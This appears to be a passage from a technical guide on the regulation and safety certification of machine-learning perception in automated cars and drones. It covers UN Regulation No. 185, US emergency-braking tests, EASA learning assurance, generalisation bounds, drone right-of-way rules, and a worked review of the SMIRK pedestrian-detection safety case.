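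The United Nations (2026) notified the members of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object, which would mean at least 13 of the 62. A rejection is unlikely, because more than half of the members took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour. The regulation covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and two classes of light vehicle (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

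The United States belongs only to the 1998 agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of a new technical regulation, or explain in writing why it cannot. The text imposes no duty on anyone selling cars in the US until that process produces a US rule, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the US will not copy the text into law. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China's delegate told a meeting in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

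The rules require four kinds of evidence from the manufacturer:

- A *safety management system*, meaning the company's procedures for finding, tracking and correcting hazards throughout a vehicle's life. Internal and external auditors check it periodically.
- A *safety case* for the automated driving system.
- Tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
- Monitoring and reporting after release, supported by a data recorder in the vehicle.

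Each type of test compensates for a weakness of the others. Simulation can vary conditions such as fog and pedestrians' clothing thousands of times, but its images are artificial. Track tests use the real camera but cover only a few staged scenes. Road tests include unplanned events, but rare dangers hardly ever appear in them.

The manufacturer also has to show that its simulation tools are credible and that it understands their limits. The authority can demand demonstrations or further tests. For a camera, the strongest evidence would be the paired tests described earlier, because a simulation can match the real failure rate and still not reproduce some of the real failures.

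The draft that Sidley describes has a brief requirement for perception: the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. It doesn't specify a detection distance, a miss rate or a type of sensor, so a camera-only car can comply if its safety case is good enough.

The list of relevant objects is also partly unsettled. An annex describes the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026 an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some delegates questioned whether the vehicle would then have to respond to insects. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the delegates postponed the question.

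### How the guidance treats evidence

A separate guidance document is meant to explain what all this requires in practice. The working party submitted it in November 2026, and members expect to vote on it in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It creates no new obligations. The proposals that delegates made for it in spring 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), leave the manufacturer a lot of freedom:

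| Subject | What the proposal contained |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Judge it by environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules together, since none is enough alone |
| Other road users | Include a broad range of real behaviour and characteristics found in the operational design domain |
| Sample size | Encourage calculations that justify the number of participants |
| Tests of the fallback | Explain the choice and number of scenarios; earlier references to statistical methods removed |
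| Confirmatory tests | Let the assessor choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain, and allow virtual tests |
| Collisions during testing | Find the root cause and, if the system contributed, show before approval how the manufacturer has dealt with it |

The requirement on other road users helps the minorities discussed earlier the most. A manufacturer whose operational design domain includes city pavements would find it hard to argue that wheelchair users are irrelevant. But a test may include too few wheelchair users to show that the system detects them reliably. If the system misses none in 20 encounters, the upper bound on its miss rate for them is still 14%.

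Under an amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers comparing a system with a human driver should explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do. Here too, different approaches are acceptable, and none is preferred in advance.

Delegates have already found problems that affect perception. A British paper lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment, as well as assessments with no matching requirement. Japan has proposed examining *end-to-end* systems, in which one AI model does everything from processing the image to deciding how to drive. Such a system may not produce a list of detected objects. Without that list, an assessor could observe only whether the car brakes, and could not count missed pedestrians or check a perception contract.

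The Netherlands proposes regulating AI by auditing how manufacturers manage it. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), each company would run an audited AI management system covering data, development, testing and changes. AI products would then not need special test procedures, and model updates would not each need a new approval, which would speed up fixes. However, a retrained network can fail where the old one did not, and a well-run process does not show whether it has.

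### A fixed test: automatic emergency braking in the US

FMVSS 127 is a US safety standard that NHTSA issued in April 2024 for new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg), whether a person or a computer drives them. It prescribes the test scenes, the speeds and the required result. The car must warn the driver and brake automatically, and it passes only if it does not touch the target.

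| Scene | Test speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses from the right | 10 to 60 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult runs from the left | 10 to 60 km/h | Day |
| Child runs out from behind parked cars | 10 to 50 km/h | Day |
| Adult stands in the car's path | 10 to 55 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult walks away in the car's path | 10 to 65 km/h | Day and night |
| Stopped vehicle, driver does not brake | 10 to 80 km/h | Day |
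| Stopped vehicle, driver brakes too gently | 70 to 100 km/h | Day |

In other tests, the vehicle ahead is moving more slowly or braking. The system must also apply the brakes outside the test speeds, up to 145 km/h for a vehicle and 73 km/h for a pedestrian, but it does not have to avoid contact at those untested speeds. To limit false detections, the car must also drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking noticeably harder than the driver does.

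The night tests are hard for a camera. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 28 m to stop, so the detector has to find the pedestrian at that distance by headlight alone, on both low and high beam.

NHTSA tests on dry roads without rain or fog, and does not let the car drive towards or away from a low sun. These exclusions make the results repeatable, but they also remove the conditions involved in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating. A car could therefore pass every test and still perform poorly in those conditions.

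The 2024 rule sets a compliance date of 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. In November 2024 NHTSA clarified the requirements for warnings and corrected an error in the test with the hidden child. The carmakers' main trade association challenged the standard in court in January 2025, so developers should check the date before planning around it.

### What a few track runs show

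The last two columns give the chance that a car with a weak detector would complete a given number of independent runs without touching the pedestrian target.

| Runs without contact | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Passes if it fails 1 in 5 | Passes if it fails 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 1% | 82% |

Twenty runs are enough to expose a car that fails one time in five, but they rarely expose one that fails one time in 100. No track programme could include nearly enough runs to test the braking car's target of one failure in 10,000.

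This calculation is too pessimistic about braking. A car's brakes behave much the same from run to run, so stopping in time from 60 km/h is good evidence that the car can also stop in time from 40 km/h. But the calculation is too optimistic about perception, because every run uses the same dummy in the same clothes. If the correlation between runs is 0.9, the formula for effective sample size reduces five runs to 1.1. The test is therefore much better evidence about braking and timing than about whether the detector can find people who look different from the dummy.

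### Process rules or fixed tests

The main criticism of the UN approach is that the manufacturer chooses both the numerical target it must meet and the evidence that it does so. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It also warned that, without independent evaluation, the safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether the car is safe enough.

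In the braking example, whether the car passes can depend on how often the manufacturer assumes a miss causes serious harm. Suppose tests establish that a car misses no more than one pedestrian in 30,000. The car passes if the manufacturer assumes, as before, that one miss in ten causes serious harm, but not if it assumes one in two. A manufacturer can therefore get a car to pass by making an optimistic assumption, without falsifying anything.

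Fixed tests leave no such choice, and the public seems to support them. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults in December 2024, 59% strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to check whether automated vehicles detect people and objects as well as a human driver.

Defenders of process rules can reply that published tests encourage manufacturers to design for the test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, exposed in 2015, detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Even without such deception, a perception team could get a misleading result by adding pictures of the official dummy to its training data. Fixed tests also cannot cover the whole operational design domain, because its conditions combine in too many ways for a rule to list.

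Both objections are sound, but they apply to different uses of the two methods. A fixed test is a good minimum requirement but poor evidence of safety in general. A safety case can cover the whole operational design domain, but only if an independent reviewer with access to the data can challenge the manufacturer's assumptions. Confirmatory tests that the assessor chooses and keeps secret would help with both problems, because the manufacturer couldn't train for them.

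This matters most in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA usually investigates only after the vehicles are on the road. Under this system, no official would review a safety case before a vehicle's release. Consumer Reports therefore wants independent verification and wants existing safety standards to apply in addition to any safety case. It also asks for the number of miles driven with the automated system engaged, because crash counts are hard to interpret without it.

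### The EU's vehicle rules and the AI Act

The EU already combines both methods. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, an approval authority assesses the manufacturer's safety concept and safety management, and the vehicle must pass tests such as the one in which a pedestrian crosses while the vehicle drives at up to 60 km/h. Unlike in the US, the manufacturer needs this approval before it can sell the vehicle.

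The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, mostly leaves road vehicles to the EU type-approval system. It classes AI that serves as a safety component of a vehicle as high-risk, but its detailed requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to vehicles under type approval. These requirements include risk management, suitable training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Commission must instead take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

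A company that trains a pedestrian detector therefore does not need a separate assessment under the AI Act to get the car approved. It should still expect questions about its training data, because later changes to the vehicle rules can add the Act's data requirements.

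## Meeting the rules and standards for drones and aircraft

Regulators of road vehicles mostly let manufacturers choose a tolerable failure rate. Aviation regulators set the rate themselves and make it depend on how much harm the failure could do. These are the usual limits for large passenger aircraft:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Development level |
|---|---|---|---|
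| Catastrophic | The aircraft crashes and most people on board die | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | A few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | The crew's workload rises considerably | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | The crew's workload rises slightly | 10⁻³ | D |
| None | Safety stays the same | No limit | E |

Small aircraft have looser limits. For the simplest light aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows one catastrophic failure per million flight hours.

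Engineers find the right row by listing the aircraft's functions, working out what would happen if each one failed, and tracing each failure to the components that could cause it. The right row depends on how the aircraft uses the component. If a camera system gives wrong landing guidance in clear weather, a pilot will probably notice and correct it. In an aircraft without a pilot, the same guidance could cause a crash.

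The probability limits suit hardware that breaks at random. For programming errors, engineers follow a development process that gets stricter with each level, instead of calculating a probability. The software standard DO-178C has 26 objectives at level D, 62 at C and 71 at A. A trained network needs both kinds of evidence, because it is software but also has an error rate that testers can measure. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) therefore gives its runway detector both a development level (C) and a maximum failure probability (10⁻⁴ per approach).

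### Why a network does not fit DO-178C

Under DO-178C, a developer links every requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests that check them. The links must also work in reverse, so that a reviewer can trace any line back to its requirement and find code that no requirement calls for.

A network has no such links in either direction, so a reviewer can't tell from its numbers whether it has learned to detect the runway itself or a marking beside it, like the one that misled the taxiing Cessna.

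Code coverage is as uninformative here as it is under ISO 26262. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller computer in the aircraft, which can change the network's results slightly.

### Learning assurance step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to fill this gap with *learning assurance*, a set of planned activities for finding and correcting errors in the way a network learns. For the drone that must avoid other aircraft, the steps would be roughly as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

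1. *Define the domain.* The developer lists the conditions in which the detector has to work, such as types of aircraft, distances, backgrounds and positions of the sun, and requires detection by 1,400 m.
2. *Show that the data cover it.* Six types of aircraft, four distance bands, four backgrounds and five sun positions give 480 combinations. If the data contain no gliders in front of clouds, the developer has to record some or exclude them from the domain. Someone also has to check the labels and keep the training and test data separate.
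3. *Train.* Training takes place before the flight, and the network doesn't change afterwards. The developer records the data, settings and software behind each version, so that an engineer can trace an error back to its source.
4. *Verify generalisation and robustness.* The developer measures the miss rate on independent data, calculates a bound on the error for new images, and tests how small disturbances and unusual conditions affect the output.
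5. *Implement.* The developer converts the network for the drone's computer and shows that it still performs as well. A later change of computer requires a new analysis of which evidence still holds.
6. *Monitor.* The drone records data in service, and the operator looks for falling performance and for conditions that differ from the training data.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements on the way down and tests on the way up. Learning assurance has one V for training and checking the network and another for implementing it and checking it on the aircraft, so EASA calls the process W-shaped.

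EASA also wants explanations of the network's outputs. Engineers need them to investigate errors, and pilots need them to decide whether to follow the system's advice. If nobody can explain the network well enough, the developer has to add other safety measures.

Developers must choose their own methods for meeting the objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have not issued guidelines on which tools and methods to use. A developer may therefore include ten gliders in each of the 480 combinations and still not know whether ten are enough.

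### The trouble with generalisation bounds

The fourth step includes a bound on *generalisation*, which is how well a network performs on examples it was not trained on. EASA developed the W-shaped process in two joint reports with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds vision systems for aircraft, and both draw on learning theory for such bounds. A simple one states that, with probability 1 − δ,

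true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Here n is the number of independent training examples and M is the number of networks that training could have produced. M matters because training picks a network that does well on these examples, and the more candidates there are, the more likely one is to do well by luck.

For a large network with ten million parameters, each taking one of 256 possible values, M is 256 to the power of ten million, so ln M is about 55 million. With a million training images and δ = 5%, the square root is 5.3. The formula then guarantees only that the error rate is at most 530 percentage points above the training error, which is true of any network, even one that is always wrong.

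If the network makes no errors on the training examples, the bound tightens to (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n. The table compares both bounds with a test on held-out examples.

| Evidence, with no errors observed | Bound from a million examples | Examples needed to show 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples, first formula | Above 100% | 2.8 million billion |
| Training examples, sharper formula | Above 100% | 550 billion |
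| Held-out examples | 0.0003% | 30,000 |

Researchers can tighten the training bounds by accounting for how far a network can be compressed, since fewer networks have short descriptions. But even if a network fits into 100,000 bits, the sharper formula gives a bound of about 7% for a million images, which is 700 times the limit for the runway detector.

Held-out data work so much better because the developer has already chosen the network and M is 1. The bound is then the 3/n rule, so learning theory does not reduce the amount of testing needed. It does show that developers need more test data if they use those data to choose between versions. If they try 20 networks and keep one that makes no errors, M is 20, and they need 60,000 examples instead of 30,000. This is a good reason for Durand and colleagues' proposal that a separate team should keep the test images and give developers only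 the results.

### What is binding in Europe

| Document | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 (March 2024) | Objectives for machine learning that assists people or acts under their oversight | Guidance |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposal |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 (June 2026) | More AI techniques and more autonomous systems | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
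| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing systems with machine learning | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

None of these documents binds a manufacturer by itself. In the second issue of its concept paper, EASA describes the objectives as usable but not yet definitive, and offers them as an aid to approval until formal rules exist. Manufacturers must meet the existing certification rules and any special conditions that EASA sets for a particular project. EASA can refer to the concept paper in those conditions, so a manufacturer may still have to meet the paper's objectives.

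NPA 2025-07 is the start of formal rules. According to EASA, it responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as a generic framework. A second proposal is meant to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) said it would follow in 2026.

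The proposed Issue 3 matters most for drones. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2) and AI that operates with little or no human intervention (Level 3). A drone that avoids other aircraft while a remote pilot supervises is probably at Level 2. If nobody supervises it, it is at Level 3, which Issue 2 doesn't cover. The draft of Issue 3 covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026).

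Whatever the level of autonomy, EASA will at first accept only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and only at development levels C and D. EASA does not lower a network's level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. These limits rule out a network whose error alone could cause a hazardous or catastrophic failure. Under ordinary aviation practice, a level C network could still contribute to a catastrophic failure if an independent level A system would also have to fail.

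### ED-324 and the FAA's objection

ED-324, numbered ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has worked on it since 2019. The standard defines a *machine learning constituent* as a network together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The developer takes the constituent through requirements, data management, training and verification, then follows DO-178C and the hardware standard to build it into the aircraft.

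The first edition of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic control. It has the same limits as EASA's initial policy, so a developer can't use it if the hazard analysis calls for level A or B. It also doesn't cover information security or human factors. It leaves reinforcement learning to a second edition.

Publication of the standard has been delayed. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The worked examples, which would show a team building an aircraft detector how to apply the standard, are due in mid-2027. EASA has worried that the standard might come too late to support its rules.

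The FAA has a more fundamental objection, that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for the network's precision, expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small changes, for its behaviour inside and outside its domain, and for the completeness of the data. Applicants would then have to show that the deployed system meets these requirements.

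This objection is sound, since two teams can follow the same process and produce detectors with very different miss rates. But a measured miss rate is reliable only if the test data represent the sky where the drone will fly, and nobody can check that without records of how the team collected and labelled the data.

The FAA has no general rules for machine learning and agrees on the required evidence project by project. Its first agreement of this kind covers a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the tool needs only level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, present the project as proof that existing procedures can be used for a network. They can for a tool whose errors waste little more than fuel, but the project is weak evidence that they would work for a camera that has to find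 another aircraft.

### Landing by camera

Runway detection has received more of this treatment than any other vision task in aviation. It is also one of the easier cases, because a runway is large, doesn't move and appears on maps.

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports on a year-long project by Daedalean and the FAA. A neural network locates the runway in the camera image, and conventional software converts the result into the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Further software smooths the position over time, and a separate check flags unfamiliar images. The team analysed the system's use both as an aid to the pilot and in full autonomy.

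In March 2021 the team mounted the system on a Cessna 182 in Florida and flew 18 approaches over two flights, with FAA researchers present. Some were ordinary landings and others tested robustness. Lighting was a problem on the second flight because the camera's fixed aperture and 5-millisecond exposure limit made its images darker than the view from the cockpit.

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood the failures. Daedalean both built the system and wrote the report, but the FAA's presence makes the flight results more credible. The campaign was far too short to estimate a failure rate, since even 18 approaches without a failure would show only that fewer than about 15% fail.

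The analysis on the ground is more useful to other developers. The team blurred parts of runway images to find out which parts affected the network's output. It also measured how long errors persist, because smoothing removes brief errors but not lasting ones. In the hazard analysis, the team examined what could make the guidance disappear or become wrong without warning to the pilot.

### A statistical argument for certification

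Durand and colleagues, who worked at Stanford University and Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, treat the network as a black box. They think certification should be based on measured performance across the whole domain and doesn't require explaining the network's inner layers, though such explanations may help developers.

Their runway detector marks the runway's four corners. They trained it on every runway that the company's cargo airline uses, across 65 airports, and on some others. They call this "healthy operational overfitting". It makes sense for runways because the aircraft will land at the same places again, but a drone developer can't photograph every aircraft that the drone will meet.

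An algorithm called Bayesian safety validation estimated the failure probability. It picks a distance and an approach angle, simulates the image and records whether the detector succeeds. It then fits a statistical map of the failures to the results and uses the map to choose the next test. Finally, it weights the map by how often each combination of distance and angle should occur.

The estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the limit. Durand and colleagues had stopped the algorithm after 33 rounds to show what an applicant can do after a bad result. One option is to retrain the detector. Another is to switch it on only within two nautical miles of the runway, which they say would meet the limit.

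That second option needs much stronger evidence than the example provides. For the restricted detector to meet 10⁻⁴, more than 98% of the estimated failures would have to lie beyond two miles, and 33 rounds are hardly enough to establish that. The units also don't match, because the limit applies to an approach while the algorithm draws one distance at a time. An aircraft passes through every distance on its way down, so a detector that fails at only a few distances could still fail on every approach.

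The certification set contains 3,488 real images, but they come from only nine flights. If each flight counts as one independent test, nine successes show only that the failure rate is below 28%. Durand and colleagues argue that certification requires tracing only the final network and this test set, whereas EASA also wants records of the training data. Their position would be reasonable if the test set were large enough to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, but with nine flights, the training records are some of the best evidence available.

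A monitor can catch some of the remaining errors. Four corners in an image give eight coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. If one corner is badly wrong, usually no combination of position and orientation fits all eight coordinates, and the system can reject the result. Durand and colleagues check the corners' geometry. This check would not detect the error if the network accurately marked the corners of the wrong runway, so they also check whether the runway is the expected one.

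Newer research addresses several of these weaknesses. *LARD 2.0* (2026) provides larger runway datasets and a common benchmark for comparing detectors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) concerns networks that estimate their own uncertainty, which a monitor could use to reject bad results in flight. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) looks for evidence inside the network, an approach that Durand and colleagues rejected.

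### Small drones and failure-free flight hours

Full aircraft certification would cost more than most small drones could earn. Many authorities instead assess the risk of a particular operation, usually with SORA, the JARUS method that also sets the risk ratios for avoidance systems. The operator first rates the danger to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then rates the chance of meeting other aircraft. The two ratings together determine which of six assurance levels applies. A higher level requires stronger evidence about the drone, the crew and the procedures.

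Each level corresponds to a tolerable rate of losing control of the drone, from about one loss per ten flight hours at the lowest level to one per million at the highest. These rates can be much higher than for airliners because a small drone that comes down in a field usually hurts nobody. At the middle levels, a manufacturer can demonstrate the rate by flying the drones. The table uses the 3/n rule and assumes ten drones that each fly eight hours a day.

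| Tolerable rate of losing control | Hours without a loss | Duration of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 300 | 4 days |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 1 year |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 10 years |

The FAA relied on similar tests when it certified Matternet's M2 delivery drone in 2022. The method suits motors, batteries and radio links, which every flight uses. It also treats a learned component like any other, because only the test result matters.

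Flight hours are poor evidence that a camera can detect other aircraft. If a drone meets another aircraft once in 1,000 hours, a test of 3,000 hours includes about three encounters. Even if the camera detects all three in time, it could miss up to 63% of aircraft. The developer would learn far more from the 29 staged encounters needed to test the camera against JARUS's medium level. Retraining the network also makes earlier flight hours much weaker evidence.

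### Part 108 and the right of way

In the United States, operators still need individual permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. For example, dpa-AFX's *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) reports that the FAA allowed Skyways to fly one from the Louisiana coast to a Shell platform. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace much of this case-by-case approval with general rules.

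The most disputed provision concerns who gives way. Small drones must currently give way to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, this would depend partly on whether the other aircraft broadcasts its position, either through ADS-B Out, the standard radio system for this purpose, or through a simpler approved device. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, describes the change and its exceptions:

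| Crewed aircraft | Who would give way |
|---|---|
| Broadcasts its position | Drone |
| Does not broadcast | Crewed aircraft, under certain circumstances |
| Does not broadcast, but is using an airport or heliport, is in the controlled airspace around a busy airport (Class B or C), or is over one of the most densely populated areas | Drone |

A drone needs only a simple receiver to detect the aircraft in the first row. To give way to those in the last row, it must detect aircraft that send no signal, so it needs a camera, radar or similar sensor. Elsewhere, the proposal would remove much of the legal pressure to carry such a sensor.

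Drone operators have a practical case for this change. A receiver for aircraft broadcasts is light and works in cloud, while a camera has to detect an aircraft that is 30 pixels wide at 1,400 m. Without the change, every drone would need a sensor such as a camera, even where nearly all aircraft broadcast.

The objection is that pilots can't give way to a drone they can't see. From 500 m, a drone one metre wide looks as big as a 2 mm object one metre away. At a closing speed of 70 m/s, the pilot would have about seven seconds to notice it and turn. In practice, pilots would have to buy a broadcasting device to keep their right of way. This would shift the cost of avoiding collisions from drone companies to the owners of gliders and old light aircraft, some of which have no electrical system.

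The change would improve safety only if most of these owners bought the device. In the earlier example of a drone that relies on transponders, aircraft that broadcast accounted for 80% of the risk, and the overall risk ratio was 0.22. If their share rises to 95%, the ratio falls to about 0.09. If it stays at 80%, changing the right of way would mainly change who is to blame after a collision.

The FAA published the proposal almost a year late, then reopened the comment period in January 2026 specifically for the broadcasting devices and the right of way. According to Ryan, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. The White House office that reviews regulations received the final rule on 10 July 2026 and was still reviewing it on 3 December, four days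 before the statutory deadline.

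## Assembling the safety case and testing it in service

By the time a car or drone is ready for approval, its developer has a hazard analysis, test results, error bounds and perhaps a proof about the controller. A *safety case* connects them in one argument. It begins with a top claim, such as "on its approved routes, this car causes no more than 10⁻⁷ serious crashes per hour by missing pedestrians". Smaller claims, each backed by evidence, support the top claim, and assumptions link the evidence and claims. In the braking example, one assumption is the share of misses that cause serious harm. If the assumed share is too low, the argument fails even though the test results are correct.

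Dong and colleagues use this structure to break down a safety target for the whole vehicle into numerical requirements for its learned components. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published what they believe is the first complete and open safety case for a learned component in a driver assistance system.

SMIRK brakes for pedestrians on country roads in a driving simulator. When radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the guard, rejects objects that don't resemble the training images. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes fully. The researchers followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that requires 34 pieces of documentation and evidence. The table simplifies their argument. They state the first assumption and leave the others implicit.

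| Part | Claim | Main evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The pedestrian detector meets the safety requirements assigned to it | All the parts below | The hazard analysis assigned the right requirements |
| Requirements | The numerical limits express those requirements | Formal review by engineers from the partner organisations | Limits taken from earlier systems suit this one |
| Data | The images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Statistics and automatic checks | The simulated people resemble those the car will meet |
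| Model | Training produced a suitable network | Training records and internal tests | The internal test images had no influence on training |
| Verification | The network meets its limits on new images | Tests by engineers who had not helped develop it | The test platform matches the one in use |
| Operation | The detector still meets its limits inside the complete system | 38 simulated scenarios, each repeated with small random changes | The scenarios cover the domain, and the guard handles unfamiliar objects safely |

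### SMIRK's limits and results

The verification set contains 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

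The largest position error was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm. The network alone produced twice the allowed number of false detections, so SMIRK needs the guard. The guard is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the part of the image around an object and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unfamiliar. This check cut false detections within 80 m from 330 to 23, but raised misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927.

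Most of the extra misses involved one group:

| Person in the image, all distances | Missed by network alone | Missed with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Woman | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Child | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

Nearly all the missed children were more than 80 m away, where the limits do not apply. Missing the man is more serious. Each group is a single simulated figure, and the man is a construction worker, a type the training images did not include. The guard probably rejected him because his clothes were unfamiliar. Once the guard has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it, so one bad reconstruction can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. The guard, which is meant to stop the car from braking for traffic cones, therefore also makes it less likely to brake for a road worker, although the total of 3.2% is well within the limit.

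In the last row of the requirements table, the written requirement allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain two or more misses, but the test used a limit of 3%. With the guard, SMIRK missed two or more images in 2.3% of sequences, which passes the test but fails the written requirement. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

### What the simulator leaves out

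SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately limited to driving at up to 70 km/h on single-lane country roads, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

The only other objects are five geometric shapes, such as cones and cubes. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the network can learn about things that are not pedestrians. The low rate of false detections therefore does not show how the network would respond to dogs, road signs or rubbish bins. All the pedestrians also have the same radar signature, and all the shapes share a simpler one.

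SMIRK runs only in this simulator, so it is easy to show that the test platform matches the one in use, though this would be one of the hardest claims to support for a real car. In earlier work, the researchers found that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators, and they warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The limits come largely from earlier research and an example in AMLAS, not from a tolerable crash rate. The hazard analysis also assumes that a driver can brake if SMIRK misses someone. A robotaxi company that reused the safety case would lose that protection.

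### A reviewer's checks

A developer who reports results from the data used to tune a detector will make the detector look better than it is. SMIRK's developers set the detector's confidence threshold so that it produced 0.1 false detections per 100 images in their development data. With the same threshold, the network alone produced 0.42 per 100 images within 80 m on the internal test images and 0.21 on the verification images. The reviewer should ask for a log of every use of the test set, including tests of versions the developer later abandoned.

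The domain defined in the safety case may be narrower than actual use, so the reviewer should compare it with unfiltered recordings from the intended routes. If 5% of encounters fall outside the domain and the car misses 1% of the pedestrians in them, they add five misses per 10,000 encounters, which is five times the braking car's total allowance.

A safety case may assume that its test units are independent without measuring whether they are. SMIRK's 208,884 verification images, for example, show only three people, in 616 scenarios each, so they provide plenty of evidence about distance and angle but very little about appearance. The reviewer should ask what the test units have in common and recalculate the bound with fewer, more independent units.

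A safety case can fail because a claim about a component is not linked to the vehicle's behaviour. Finding 93% of pedestrians within 80 m, for example, does not establish that the car will stop. Borg and colleagues tested this link in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which had hardly slowed at impact. Because the detector had worked perfectly, a report on the detector alone would count both collisions as successes.

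If a safety case relies on five upper bounds, each calculated at 95% confidence from independent tests, all five hold in 0.95⁵ = 77% of repetitions. Without independence, the reviewer can rely on only 75%, because the five 5% error rates could add up to 25%. A more dangerous mistake is to multiply the error rates of several tests of the same claim as if the tests were independent. If two tests each have a 5% chance of passing a bad detector, multiplying gives a 1 in 400 chance that it passes both, but the actual chance may be close to 5% if both tests use the same faulty labels.

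### Recording an assumption that could defeat the claim

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a *defeater*. A developer should record each assumption whose failure would defeat the top claim, along with a test and a value at which the claim no longer holds. The example below uses the camera and radar described earlier, each of which misses one pedestrian in 1,000.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
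| Assumption | Radar misses at most 5% of the pedestrians that the camera misses |
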